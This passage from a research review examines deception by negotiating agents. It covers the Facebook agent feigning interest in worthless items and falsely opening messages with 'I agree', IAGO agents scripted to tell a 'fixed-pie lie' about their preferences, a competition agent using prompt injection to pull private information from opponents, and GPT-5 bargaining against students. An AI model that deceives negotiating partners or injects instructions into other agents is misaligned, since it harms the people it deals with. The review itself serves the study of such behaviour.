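The researchers first trained a network to imitate the dialogues. It learned to predict each word either party wrote, as well as the final division, from the number of items of each type and one party's values for them. This version wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

The second method was reinforcement learning, which makes a program's choices more likely when they lead to a high reward. One copy of the network negotiated with another copy that the researchers kept fixed. (When they let both copies change, the language drifted away from English.) After each of 4,086 practice negotiations, every word the learning copy had written received credit according to the result:

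$$R_t = \gamma^{T-t}(r-\mu)$$

Here $r$ is the agent's score, $\mu$ is the running average of its scores, $T$ is the length of the dialogue and $t$ is the word's position in it. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.95, so later words got more credit. If the agent scored 8 when its average was 5, its last word would get a credit of 3 and a word 20 places earlier would get about 1.1. A misleading request would get credit in the same way as an honest one, whether or not it had helped bring about the good result.

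The third method, which Lewis and colleagues call dialogue rollouts, works while the agent is negotiating. Before each turn, the network drafts ten possible messages. For each one, it writes five imaginary continuations of the conversation, playing both sides to the end, and averages the agent's scores. It then sends the message with the highest average. (Each score is also scaled by how likely that division seems given the dialogue.)

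Suppose only the hats are worth anything to the agent. If it asks for just the hats, the five imagined endings might be worth 10, 5, 10, 5 and 5 points, for an average of 7. If it asks for the hats and the books, they might be worth 10, 10, 5, 10 and 10, for an average of 9. The agent would therefore ask for the books too, without having to work out why that request does better.

### Strong against models, weaker against people

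Lewis and colleagues tested each version against the imitation model and against people. These averages count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Version | Score against the imitation model (agent, partner) | Deals reached | Score against people (agent, person) | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1, 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
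| Rollouts | 7.3, 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3, 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent that used both the extra training and planning scored slightly less against people than the agent that only imitated, although it did very well against the imitation model. People averaged 4.2 points against it, compared with 5.8 against the imitation-only agent.

When the agent reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points to the person's 7.1, while an agent trained by imitation alone averaged 6.2 to the person's 7.6. If the first agent had reached deals as good as these as often as the imitation agent did, it would have averaged about 6.1 points across all negotiations. But it tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and many people chose to get nothing rather than give in. The imitation model gave in more readily than people did. Since the agent had practised against that model and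 used the same kind of model to simulate its conversations, it had little chance to learn that stubbornness would drive people away.

Facebook claimed in its announcement, *Deal or no deal? Training AI bots to negotiate*, that this agent matched human negotiators. The agent slightly outscored the people it faced, but it scored well below the 6.0 that people had averaged with each other.

A follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), reported more encouraging results. Against people, a network similar to the original averaged 5.30 points when trained by imitation, 6.01 with reinforcement learning and 6.99 with rollouts. People averaged 6.64 against each other. The paper gives no agreement rates or scores for the agents' human opponents, so it doesn't show whether the agents gained at people's expense.

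In the original test, the researchers told participants that they were bargaining with other humans, and few seemed to realise otherwise. This deception was separate from anything the network learned, and it makes the results harder to compare with those of Mell and Gratch, whose agents introduced themselves as artificial intelligence.

### Giving up four worthless books

Lewis and colleagues print one dialogue to illustrate the feint. The agent in it used both methods.

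| Item | Points each to the person | Points each to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 books | 1 | 0 |
| 2 hats | 2 | 5 |
| 1 ball | 2 | 0 |

The agent first offered the person the ball in return for everything else. The person refused. The agent then said it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest, and the person accepted. The agent got 10 points and the person got 6.

Both of the agent's proposals were worth 10 points to it, so it lost nothing by dropping the books. The person gained 4 points from the change and could easily have taken it for a real concession.

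The fixed-pie lie makes a worthless sacrifice look generous in the same way. If the person assumed that the agent shared their values, the final deal would seem to give them 6 points and the agent 4. Unlike an agent using the fixed-pie lie, the Facebook agent never claimed a preference it didn't have. Its first message was an offer, and it did need the hats. Taken literally, the only false statement about preferences in the dialogue came from the person, who said the ball would give them nothing when it was worth 2 points. They may just have meant that it wasn't enough.

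It is also unclear whether the feint earned the agent anything in this dialogue. An honest agent could have asked for both hats from the start, and giving it both produces the highest possible joint value. A person who knew that the agent had no use for the books might have held out for one hat, leaving the person with 8 points and the agent with 5. The feint may have prevented that, but a single dialogue isn't enough to tell.

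Another dialogue in the same paper ended with the same scores, 10 points for the agent and 6 for the person, but the agent did not feign interest. The balls were worthless to it, and it offered them to the person immediately. It asked for the book and the hat, kept asking when the person objected, and got them.

### No count and no measured gain

Lewis and colleagues write that they found numerous cases of feigned interest. They don't report how many, in what share of negotiations, or for which versions of the agent. They also don't compare scores between negotiations with and without feigned interest. Their evidence for the tactic is a general description and one dialogue.

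Yarats and Lewis gave no figure for how often the agents feinted, although a rough count would have been possible because the researchers had every message and every true value. They did count another tactic, repeating the same message, which appeared in 12% of dialogues with the older kind of reinforcement learning and 1% with their new kind.

Counting cases of feigned interest would need a rule about what qualifies. Yarats and Lewis print a dialogue between two models in which one agent asks several times for a hat worth 1 point to it, then gives up the hat to get a book worth 9. A rule that covered only worthless items would miss this case. The same agent also tells its opponent that the balls are worthless, which is true for it, so these networks sometimes revealed what they didn't want.

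The count would also need a baseline, because an agent that asks for nearly everything and then drops whatever it values least will often seem to feign interest. The imitation model may have done this too. To measure how much feigning interest helps the agent, researchers could delete draft messages that ask for items worthless to the agent before it chooses what to send, and see whether its scores against people fall.

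The origin of the tactic is also uncertain. Facebook said that people use it regularly but that the agent discovered it for itself. In the paper, Lewis and colleagues say that the people in the training data were generally honest, so imitation alone would be unlikely to produce a deceptive message. However, the rollouts can only choose among messages that the network drafts, and it learned to draft them from people. According to a Quartz report, which Stare Into The Lights My Pretties reposted as *Facebook built an AI system that learned to lie*, Facebook was unsure whether the agent had copied the tactic or found it by chance.

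The origin of another misleading habit is clearer. Agents sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then proposed something different, which people found frustrating. Yarats and Lewis found that agents presented a new proposal as an existing agreement only when they used rollouts. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the training data, messages beginning with "I agree" usually came near the end of a negotiation and were rarely followed by more bargaining, so the network predicted that its offer would be accepted. If so, the habit came from word patterns and reward and required no idea of what the other side believed, and the feigned interest could have arisen in the same way.

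### Lying, deceiving or just asking for more

Some of the press, including International Business Times in *Facebook taught AI to negotiate, compromise like humans*, took Facebook's description of the tactic to mean that the bots had learned to lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. The published example of the tactic doesn't meet this definition, even if we assume the network had beliefs and intentions, because the agent never said anything false about what it wanted.

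Deception is broader than lying, since a true statement or an offer can also mislead. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) cite the Facebook agent as an example of deception, which they define as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require a program to have beliefs or goals. They argue that what matters for managing risk is whether a system shows patterns of behaviour that we would call deceptive in a person.

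The agent's design gives this view some support. With rollouts, the agent chose its opening demand because the conversations it simulated from that point went well, rather than just repeating a phrase that had worked before. In some of those simulations, it may have dropped its demand for the books. Many people would call it a ploy if a person looked ahead like this and asked for books they didn't want.

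But Lewis and colleagues set a higher standard for deceit, describing it as a complex skill that requires forming hypotheses about what the other side believes and that children learn relatively late. Their network predicted what the other party would write but had no separate record of what that party believed or wanted. It generated the simulated partner's words using the agent's own values. It might have represented the partner's beliefs indirectly, but nobody tested for this. Alex Rudnicky, a Carnegie Mellon researcher quoted in Axios's *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate*, found the result interesting because a bot could handle complex human behaviour without truly understanding it.

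*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a test for intent that doesn't involve looking for beliefs, and attributes it to Ward and colleagues. An agent causes an outcome intentionally if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative action just as good for the agent. The Facebook agent clearly meets this test for winning points. To apply the test to a false belief, suppose the person would think the agent wanted the books whatever it wrote. If plainly asking for the hats would then be just as good for the agent, misleading the person was part of the reason for the feint. Lewis and colleagues didn't run such a test, and the imaginary partner had no explicit beliefs for them to hold fixed.

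The Facebook paper lacks the evidence to meet even the looser definitions of deception. Park and colleagues require the false beliefs to be systematic, which one dialogue can't establish. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also defines deception without reference to intent, but requires the signal to benefit the sender, because otherwise it would just be an error. Nobody measured whether the feint benefited the agent.

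Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a similar complaint about research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. They don't discuss the Facebook agent, but their comparison with the ape-language studies of the 1970s fits it well. Those researchers collected impressive examples of signing without asking how often such signs would occur by chance. When Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. He also suggested that the animals might have just been making signs for things they liked until they got them.

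Another mundane explanation for the feint is that the agent opened high. It wanted only the hats, so any demand for more than both hats had to include something worthless to it. In this task, asking for more than you want can be the same as feigning interest. Negotiators often expect an opening demand to be inflated, and a person who treats it that way isn't misled.

The person's beliefs therefore matter more than the agent's words, but Lewis and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought the agent wanted. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later tried to measure listeners' beliefs in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, which used the same bargaining task with language models on both sides. They had a model estimate the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, then calculated how much further from the truth those beliefs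 had moved. Across their four tasks, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deceptiveness, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements, which would have missed the demand for the books.

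## How people respond: checking an agent's claims, and lying in return

A person bargaining with an agent can find out whether it will act on the values it claims, even though they can't look up its true values. They can also lie to it.

### Offering the mirror image

In 2016, Gratch and colleagues suggested a simple test in which the person offers the agent's proposed division back with the shares swapped. In the paper's fruit example, the woman pretends to like all the fruit equally and asks for the three apples. The man could offer her the oranges instead and keep the apples. If her claim were true, she would value the two deals equally, but the oranges are actually worth nothing to her. The man risks nothing, because he really does like all the fruit equally.

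On the four-good table, an agent using the fixed-pie lie offers the person five shipments of spices and two of bananas, and keeps everything else. The reverse offer has these values:

| Deal | Person's points | Agent's points by its claimed values | Agent's true points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's proposal | 26 | 24 | 41 |
| The same deal reversed | 24 | 26 | 9 |

An agent that really shared the person's preferences would gain 2 points from the reversal and should accept it, while the lying agent would lose 32 and be left with 9. The liar can accept the 9 points, which is still better than its fallback of 4, or refuse a deal that would be better for it if its stated preferences were true. Gratch and colleagues point out that a liar that contradicts its stated preferences damages its reputation for honesty.

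If the agent accepts, the person gets 24 points, well short of the 35 from an honest negotiation, and the joint value is only 33. The reverse offer is therefore more useful for testing the agent's claims than for reaching a deal. On IAGO, the person could make a smaller, partial offer, such as giving up one shipment of spices for two bars of gold. That swap would make no difference to the person, or to an agent with the same values, but a lying agent would lose 5 points. A refusal would be weaker evidence of lying than a refusal of the full reverse offer, since an honest agent with nothing to gain might also say no.

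Honest agents refuse reverse offers too. An agent that has truthfully said it likes iron best, and has proposed the 35–35 deal, would get only 15 points if the shares were swapped, so its refusal fits what it has said. The person therefore has to remember the agent's claims and work out, under time pressure, what the swapped deal would be worth to the agent if those claims were true. The agent may also have an excuse. Gratch and colleagues mention a negotiator who claims to get a bonus for having all three apples, and an agent could say something similar about a full set of iron bars. They did not test whether people think of making reverse offers, or whether those who do get better deals.

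They also note that customers could compare what they were told if a company lied to them in different ways. The fixed-pie lie is especially vulnerable to this, because the agent claims to want whatever each customer wants.

### Comparing words with offers

An IAGO agent can run a limited check on what people tell it. It works out a person's ranking by ruling out the orders that don't fit their statements. If someone says they like iron more than gold and gold more than bananas, only four of the 24 possible orders are left. If they then say they like bananas more than iron, no order fits, so at least one of the statements must be wrong.

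This check only catches people who contradict themselves. A liar who copies the other side's whole ranking never does.

It is harder for a liar to keep its statements consistent with its offers. Johnson and Gratch describe a model by Nazari that estimates a negotiator's preferences separately from statements and from offers. For statements, it subtracts the number of unfavourable remarks about a good from the number of favourable ones. For offers, it divides the amount of a good that the negotiator claims by the amount they give away. In the lying agent's proposal above, the ratio is 0 to 5 for spices and 3 to 2 for bananas, and the agent keeps all the gold and iron. The offer therefore implies that the agent values spices least, although its statements rank them first.

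Nazari's model averages the two estimates, which makes sense if people are mostly honest, but averaging would hide a conflict between them. To catch a lie, one would compare the estimates instead. A gap between them isn't proof of lying, because offers also depend on what a negotiator thinks the other side wants. An agent that values spices highly might still offer some because the person keeps asking for them.

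Johnson and Gratch tested how well people and agents interpret each other's offers when the agent is truthful. They recruited 280 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 232 after attention checks. Each participant played a job candidate who had seven minutes to agree on a salary, bonus, stock options and vacation with an agent playing the HR manager. Both sides cared most about salary and valued stock options equally, but the candidate cared more about the bonus and the agent more about vacation.

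The researchers had some agents estimate the candidate's preferences from statements alone and others from both statements and offers. Separately, they had some agents choose offers that revealed as little as possible about the agent's own preferences, and others choose offers that revealed as much as possible. In the paper's examples, which have ten levels per issue, an offer of levels 5, 6, 6 and 5 reveals little. An offer of 4, 9, 7 and 6 concedes the most on bonuses and the least on salary, so a candidate could infer what the agent cares about.

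Agents that used the candidate's offers estimated the candidate's preferences more accurately (p = .001). Johnson and Gratch report that candidates, in contrast, ranked the agent's priorities less accurately when its offers were revealing. That result is uncertain, because the printed test statistic (F(1,187) = 1.458) would give a p-value of about .23, not the .002 printed beside it. Either way, there is no sign that revealing offers helped people understand the agent. Candidates in all four conditions thought they understood its goals fairly well, with an average rating of 5.2 out of 7.

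They did get better deals from the revealing offers, averaging 40.8 points against 36.3. The two example offers suggest why. In the study's payoff table, the revealing one is worth 7 points more to the candidate and 3 less to the agent, because it concedes bonuses, which matter to the candidate but hardly at all to the agent. The candidate can benefit from accepting such an offer without working out why the agent made it. Yet among people whose agent listened only to statements, those who received revealing offers were less satisfied with the outcome (4.98 against 5.65 out of 7).

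These agents told the truth, so their words and offers agreed. A person facing a lying agent has to notice that the two disagree, which is probably harder. If people rarely draw conclusions from offers they only receive, the reverse offer has the advantage of making the agent give a direct yes or no.

### Signals in face-to-face bargaining

Software may be better at spotting these conflicts. Nazari and Gratch compared the misrepresentation game with a large collection of recorded face-to-face negotiations between people. According to the paper's abstract, deceptive negotiators gave off signals that an algorithm could use to detect them. The abstract also reports that the model captured how dishonest negotiators won while seeming fair, even though nobody had restricted them to a fixed sequence of questions and one final offer. This supports the theory, which rested on strong assumptions.

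Such an algorithm would be less useful the more often it accused honest people. Suppose 28 of every 100 negotiators misrepresent a preference, the rate O'Connor and Carnevale found in their negotiations, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It would flag about 22 liars and 14 honest people, so roughly four in ten of its accusations would be false. When it flags someone, a negotiator would do better to ask a question or make a reverse offer than to walk out.

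### Lying first to an agent that copies

A person who suspects an agent of copying their preferences can exploit the copying. Gratch and colleagues suggest that one side might announce false preferences before the other side moves, to protect itself or gain an advantage. The four-good table shows how this could work against the fixed-pie lie.

Suppose the person guesses that the agent really wants iron and gold, and claims to rank the goods iron, gold, bananas, spices. The agent says it has the same ranking, which is true. Both sides now seem to be competing for the same goods, and an even split gives each 25 points. The person proposes to take all the spices and bananas, two bars of gold and one of iron. This share is worth 25 points by the person's claimed values but 40 by their real ones, while the agent gets 25.

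An honest person who believed the lying agent would have got 26 points, and two honest parties would have got 35 each. So the person gains a lot by lying, but only if they guess the agent's ranking correctly and the agent accepts their false claim. If they guess wrong, they may end up with iron.

### What people would let their own agents do

People may also become more willing to deceive after a bad experience. Mell, Lucas and Gratch, in *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), studied this by asking people how they would program an agent to negotiate for them. Participants rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"), bargained for up to ten minutes with one of four IAGO agents, and then rated the tactics again.

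Two of the agents were tough. They opened by demanding nearly everything, made one moderate concession when the person objected, and then conceded in much smaller steps. The other two made fair offers throughout. In each pair, one agent was polite and the other rude. All four answered questions about their preferences truthfully, so the experiment tests how people respond to hard bargaining without lies.

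The tough agents earned more than the fair ones (36.6 points versus 32.1), and people earned less against the tough agents (24.7 versus 30.1). Whether the agent was polite or rude made no significant difference to either score or to people's willingness to authorise deception.

The researchers grouped three kinds of tactic under "deception". Misrepresentation covers lying about one's interests, exaggerating one's alternatives and denying information that is true. Withholding covers keeping priorities or a bottom line hidden. The third kind is the strategic use of negative emotions, such as showing anger to get a concession. The average ratings before and after the negotiation were as follows:

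| Tactic | Met a tough agent | Met a fair agent | Test of the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 3.63 → 4.09 | 3.96 → 3.84 | p = .03 |
| Negative emotion | 3.59 → 3.99 | 3.93 → 3.50 | p = .006 |
| All three kinds combined | 4.10 → 4.32 | 4.30 → 3.99 | p = .02 |

The table leaves out withholding because the agent's toughness did not affect it. People became slightly less keen on withholding whichever agent they had met (5.19 before, 4.91 after). The overall score therefore combines two different patterns, and the misrepresentation result is the one relevant to lying.

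The effect is small. The difference in how much the groups' ratings changed accounts for about 2% of the variation in misrepresentation ratings that other factors in the analysis leave unexplained. Before negotiating, people assigned a fair agent happened to rate misrepresentation 0.33 points higher than the others did, and afterwards they rated it 0.25 points lower than the others. This later difference is about as large as its standard error, so ratings taken only after the negotiation would not have shown a reliable difference.

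Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) reanalysed this experiment and added two surveys in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*. They report that the combined score fell significantly after a fair agent (p = .03), but that its rise after a tough agent was not significant by itself (p = .16). The evidence that fair agents made people less willing to deceive is therefore stronger than the evidence that tough agents made them more willing.

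There may also be a problem with who was left in the analysis. The 2020 paper counts 190 participants, of whom 110 had met a tough agent and only 80 a fair one, although the researchers assigned people to the four agents at equal rates. They had excluded 45 people for failing attention checks or running out of time. The fair agents left most items undecided until late, so they may have caused more of the timeouts. If so, some of the people most frustrated by the fair agents are missing. (The 2018 paper gives a larger total of 225, but its tests of endorsement also fit 190 people.)

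The effect remained when Mell and colleagues controlled for points earned, which counts against the explanation that people wanted revenge for losing. They suggest that people respond to hard bargaining in kind but don't distinguish between the tactic the agent used and the ones they would use in return.

### Lying in person or through an agent

The two surveys in the 2020 paper asked people to imagine negotiating for something important, such as a car or a house. The researchers told some participants that they would negotiate for themselves and others that they would program an agent to do it.

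In the larger survey, of 741 people, those who imagined programming an agent endorsed deception more (4.17 against 3.86, p = .001), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap was similar in the second survey, of 173 people (4.00 against 3.74), but it was not significant (p = .18).

People with more negotiating experience also endorsed deception more, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.31. In the larger survey, this was mainly true of people who imagined negotiating for themselves. So novices were more comfortable with deception when an agent would do it for them, while experienced negotiators were fairly comfortable with it either way.

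Mell and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by de Melo and colleagues, in which people who programmed an agent treated others more fairly than people who acted directly. The different tasks may explain the disagreement. De Melo's participants had to specify a response to every possible offer, which could have made them think harder about fairness. Rating a general tactic such as "exaggerates the attractiveness of your alternatives" doesn't require people to consider what the other person would lose.

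The surveys also suggest that people see a moral difference between withholding information and lying. In the larger one, average ratings were 5.09 for withholding and 5.18 for tough bargaining, both well above the midpoint of the scale, but 3.69 for misrepresentation. The other two studies in the paper show the same gap. Many people would apparently let an agent refuse to discuss its priorities but hesitate to let it state false ones.

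All of these figures measure what people said they would authorise. No agent went on to lie for them, and participants faced no consequences for their ratings. The ratings might therefore overstate or understate how likely someone is to use misrepresentation. For example, someone who rates it 2 out of 7 might use it as soon as a negotiation goes badly.

### Lies people actually told

IAGO logs participants' behaviour. In *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality*, Jahan and Mell (2024) counted a participant as deceptive if they stated a false preference or claimed an alternative deal they didn't have. A technical fault left the researchers with logs of lying for only 64 of the 258 people who bargained with an agent.

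After the negotiation, participants rated how far they agreed that they had been truthful throughout. Those who had lied gave themselves significantly lower ratings (p = .002, or .014 without assuming equal variances). So people were at least somewhat willing to admit lying to a machine, and researchers can learn something by asking them. But this is a difference between groups, and the paper doesn't report how many liars claimed to have been honest.

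The study's findings about personality are based on these self-reports rather than on logged lies. For example, people who scored high on openness were more likely to say both that they had been truthful and that deception was necessary to succeed. Jahan and Mell interpret this as a possible moral conflict. A more mundane possibility is that some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which would raise all three scores.

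In *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, Jahan and Mell had 82 people bargain with a scripted opponent. They told some it was a human and others it was an AI. Each person then chose whether to share their facial expressions by webcam. The researchers said the person's avatar would display these expressions, but the system transmitted nothing.

| Choice | People | Lied | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
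| Shared webcam | 54 | 9 (16.7%) | 20.9 |
| Withheld webcam | 28 | 11 (39.3%) | 25.5 |

The counts, calculated from the percentages, reproduce the odds ratio in the paper. Jahan and Mell say that people who shared their webcam were 69% less likely to lie, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The share of people who lied was about 58% lower.

People who kept their webcams off scored 4.6 points more than those who did not, a large difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Lying probably explains only a small part of this, and something else about those people must explain the rest. After accounting for the webcam choice, liars scored 4.1 points more than people who told the truth. At that rate, the difference of about 23 percentage points in the two webcam groups' lying rates would account for roughly 0.9 of the 4.6 points.

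Participants chose whether to share their webcam video, so hiding their faces may not have caused any lying. Competitiveness might lead a person to keep the camera off, bargain hard and lie. To find out whether being watched makes people more honest, researchers would have to assign the webcam setting at random.

The opponent's supposed identity, assigned at random, had no significant effect on lying (p = .60) or on scores (p = .13), though people felt more engaged when they thought they were bargaining with a human (3.38 against 2.96, p = .049). The result on lying is weak evidence that people lie equally to humans and agents. With about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points in the rate of lying.

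Overall, 20 of the 82 participants (24%) lied. That is close to the 28% O'Connor and Carnevale found in negotiations between people, but the task was different, and Jahan and Mell don't say what they counted as a lie in the webcam experiment. Their 2024 study combined false preferences and false alternatives into one yes-or-no measure, so falsely claiming to prefer gold to spices counts the same as inventing a rival offer. Neither study can show which kind of lie people favour or which earned them more.

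### Practising against a liar

Gratch and colleagues said they studied lying partly to teach people to deal with it. They were developing a tutoring system in which students would bargain with computer opponents, learn to detect and avoid deception, and practise tactics such as the reverse offer. Software suits this purpose because it can tell every student the same lie and then reveal its true values, which a human opponent might be reluctant to do.

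The idea is plausible, but Gratch and colleagues presented no evidence that such practice works. Research on whether people learn from more sophisticated opponents is mixed. Johnson and Gratch cite a study by Stevens and colleagues in which students who practised with an agent that reasoned about their thinking got better outcomes in a single-issue negotiation. But in Johnson and Gratch's own experiment, bargaining with an agent that read offers well did not help people understand the agent better. The single seven-minute session may have been too short, and it included no feedback. People who never learn that an agent lied have no reason to bargain differently next time.

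Practice could also have unwanted effects. If a few minutes with a tough but honest agent can make people slightly more willing to authorise misrepresentation, repeated sessions with a lying one might do the same. Students would also learn how the lie works. A trial of this training should therefore compare students who practise with lying agents to those who practise with honest ones, then have both groups bargain with new opponents of each kind. It should record the students' own lies and their scores.

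The honest opponents matter because students could otherwise learn to distrust everyone. On the four-good table, a person loses 9 points by believing the fixed-pie lie and 31 by walking away from an honest agent. To raise their scores, training that made students suspicious would have to save them from at least four successful lies for every honest deal it led them to refuse.

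## Language-model negotiators bargaining with people

A scripted agent can tell people only the lies its designers wrote for it. A language-model negotiator uses a large language model to write its messages and offers, so it can answer anything a person types, and it may lie even if nobody has asked it to.

Some people already bargain with language-model agents. *FishBargain* (2025) describes one that haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) report that procurement professionals use AI to negotiate with suppliers over non-critical purchases.

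Since Facebook's 2017 experiment, much of the research has had models negotiate with each other, and some tactics that work on models would probably fail with people. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a model that offered $350, received a counteroffer of $375, and then offered less than $350. The other model still made a deal, but a person would probably have stopped conceding. MIT Sloan reports on a competition in which one of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, inserting instructions meant to make its opponents reveal private information. A person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate.

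Some studies include people but don't have them bargain with language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares how people and language models behave in the same game, but not how they perform against each other.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 167 negotiations involving business students. The students bargained with the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 144 of these and with each other in the other 23.

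### Six scenarios and a measure of success

Zhu and colleagues adapted their scenarios from negotiation courses for MBA students.

| Scenario | What the two sides negotiate | Who negotiated |
|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | A job offer with several terms | Pairs of students; two copies of one model |
| Hire Talent | A similar job offer with seven terms | Students and GPT-5; different models |
| Main Street | The price of a small property | Students and GPT-5 |
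| Service Quote | The price of a contractor's work | Different models |
| IP License | An upfront payment for an invention, and a bonus if regulators approve it | Different models |
| Site Purchase | A sale that one side's requirements make unacceptable to the other | Two copies of one model, as a screening test |

Each side knows its own values and BATNA but not the other's. They write whatever they like to each other for up to six rounds. In Main Street and Service Quote, they negotiate only over price, so neither can tell the fixed-pie lie, which requires a second good to trade. A negotiator can still lie about its limit or invent facts to support it.

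The main measure is each side's "pie share". The pie is the total amount that the two sides gain over their BATNAs. If a deal is worth $u_1$ and $u_2$ to the two sides, and their BATNAs are worth $b_1$ and $b_2$, then the first side's share is

$$p_1 = \frac{u_1-b_1}{(u_1-b_1)+(u_2-b_2)}$$

On the four-good table, where each side gets 4 points without a deal, the honest 35–35 deal gives each side a gain of 31 and half of the pie. The fixed-pie lie gives the agent 41 points and the person 26, for gains of 37 and 22, so the agent's share is 63%. An agent that honestly refused less than 41 points could get the same share. Pie share therefore shows who did better, but not whether lying was the reason. It is also undefined when there is no deal.

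To rank 13 models, Zhu and colleagues had every pair play both roles in Hire Talent, IP License and Service Quote. They then estimated each model's skill, $\theta$, with a version of the Bradley–Terry–Luce method, which normally ranks players by wins and losses. Theirs uses the size of each share instead. The expected share for the model in the first role is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = (\theta_1-\theta_2)+\gamma x+\phi_s$$

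$\theta_1-\theta_2$ is the difference in skill. The term $\gamma x$ adjusts for who speaks first, where $x$ is 1 if the model in the first role speaks first and −1 if the other model does. $\phi_s$ is the built-in advantage of the first role in scenario $s$. Actual shares vary around $\mu$ according to a beta distribution, which suits quantities between 0 and 1.

In Service Quote, GPT-5 had an estimated skill of 0.46, compared with 0 for the reference model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If neither model had an advantage from role or speaking order, GPT-5 would be expected to get 61% of the pie against Gemini. The role advantage, $\phi_s$, was 0.477, so between two equally skilled models, the one in the first role would be expected to get 62%. Having the better role therefore helped about as much as being the top model instead of the reference.

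GPT-5 ranked first overall. The ranking covers only models, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with people.

### GPT-5 against business students

The students were finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school, and they knew they were bargaining with an AI. Zhu and colleagues tested two versions of the agent. The basic version had only its role instructions and the conversation so far. The planning version also wrote private notes before each message, first on what each side had offered and seemed to want, then on what to do next.

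Main Street was a class exercise in which the student always sold the property and GPT-5 always bought it. Hire Talent was a take-home assignment, and the researchers assigned the roles of recruiter and candidate at random. These are the average gains over each side's BATNA in the negotiations that Zhu and colleagues selected for their main analysis, all of which ended in a deal:

| | Main Street, basic | Main Street, planning | Hire Talent, planning |
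|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 34 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-5's gain | $116,279 | $124,824 | 22,682 points |
| Student's gain | $83,721 | $75,176 | 28,388 points |
| GPT-5's pie share | 58.1% | 62.4% | 46.2% |

In Main Street, the total gain was always $200,000, and GPT-5 averaged about $120,600 of it. The basic and planning versions both did significantly better than the students (p = .019 and p < .0001, respectively), but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = .21). In Hire Talent, the students got slightly more, but the difference was not significant (p = .27). Zhu and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of a medium or larger difference.

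The researchers interpret Main Street as showing that GPT-5 outperformed trained students, but the fixed roles make this uncertain. GPT-5 was always the buyer, and no students bargained with each other over the property, so buying may have been easier than selling. In Service Quote, the better role alone gave one of two equally skilled models 62% of the pie, and GPT-5 averaged 60% in Main Street. The buyer's role may have helped GPT-5 less than that, or not at all, but the experiment can't rule out that the role explains the whole result.

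In Hire Talent, where the researchers balanced the roles, GPT-5 had no clear advantage. But the students had also just had a lesson on trading one term for another, and at home they may have had more time to think or asked another language model for help. The result therefore doesn't show that the roles caused GPT-5's lead in Main Street.

The prize may have made students more willing to settle. Completing a deal gave them a chance to win $200 in a lottery, and accepting a low price did not reduce the prize. But they had other reasons to bargain well, since they received individual feedback and had to write about their strategy and performance.

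Only 7 of 89 negotiations failed in Main Street and 4 of 55 in Hire Talent. If the analyzed Main Street deals are typical and each failure counts as no gain, GPT-5 would average about $111,000 and the students about $73,000. By contrast, the 2017 Facebook agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts reached a deal in only 57% of its negotiations with people. The tasks and incentives differed, but GPT-5 could evidently ask for a large share without losing many deals.

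### Instructions to win

The planning prompt instructed GPT-5 to aim for "the highest feasible value", mainly by trading low-priority terms for high-priority ones, and to give a "brief, selective rationale" when this would make the agent more credible or help it get more. It did not instruct the agent either to lie or to be honest. The prompt for the agent's private notes on the negotiation forbade invented facts, but this rule did not cover what the agent told the student. The paper doesn't print the role instructions, which may have contained more about honesty.

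The planning version was therefore instructed to win. Its behaviour could show whether a model lies to people when lying might help and nobody has asked it to. Researchers would have to tell a model to lie to learn how well it can, and tell it to be honest to learn whether that instruction prevents lying. Zhu and colleagues don't describe giving either instruction in their sessions with students.

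### Which lies the researchers counted

Zhu and colleagues measured false statements but reported the rates only for negotiations between models. They gave GPT-5 each transcript and both sides' private instructions, and had it look for invented facts, false claims about the speaker's own BATNA or limits, and false claims about the rules.

The judge's instructions say that opinions, preferences and vague remarks are not lies unless they include a concrete false rule or number. Applied to the agent on the four-good table, its rules would give roughly these results:

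| Statement | Counted as a lie? |
|---|---|
| "I get 30 points if we don't agree." | Yes, because its BATNA is 4 points |
| "My boss won't let me give up any spices." | Yes, if its instructions mention no such boss |
| "I like spices best." | No, because it is a statement of preference |
| "I don't have much room to move." | No, because it is vague |

An agent could tell the fixed-pie lie in every negotiation and still have a lie rate of zero, so these rates are not comparable with results for lying agents on IAGO, whose lies were all about preferences.

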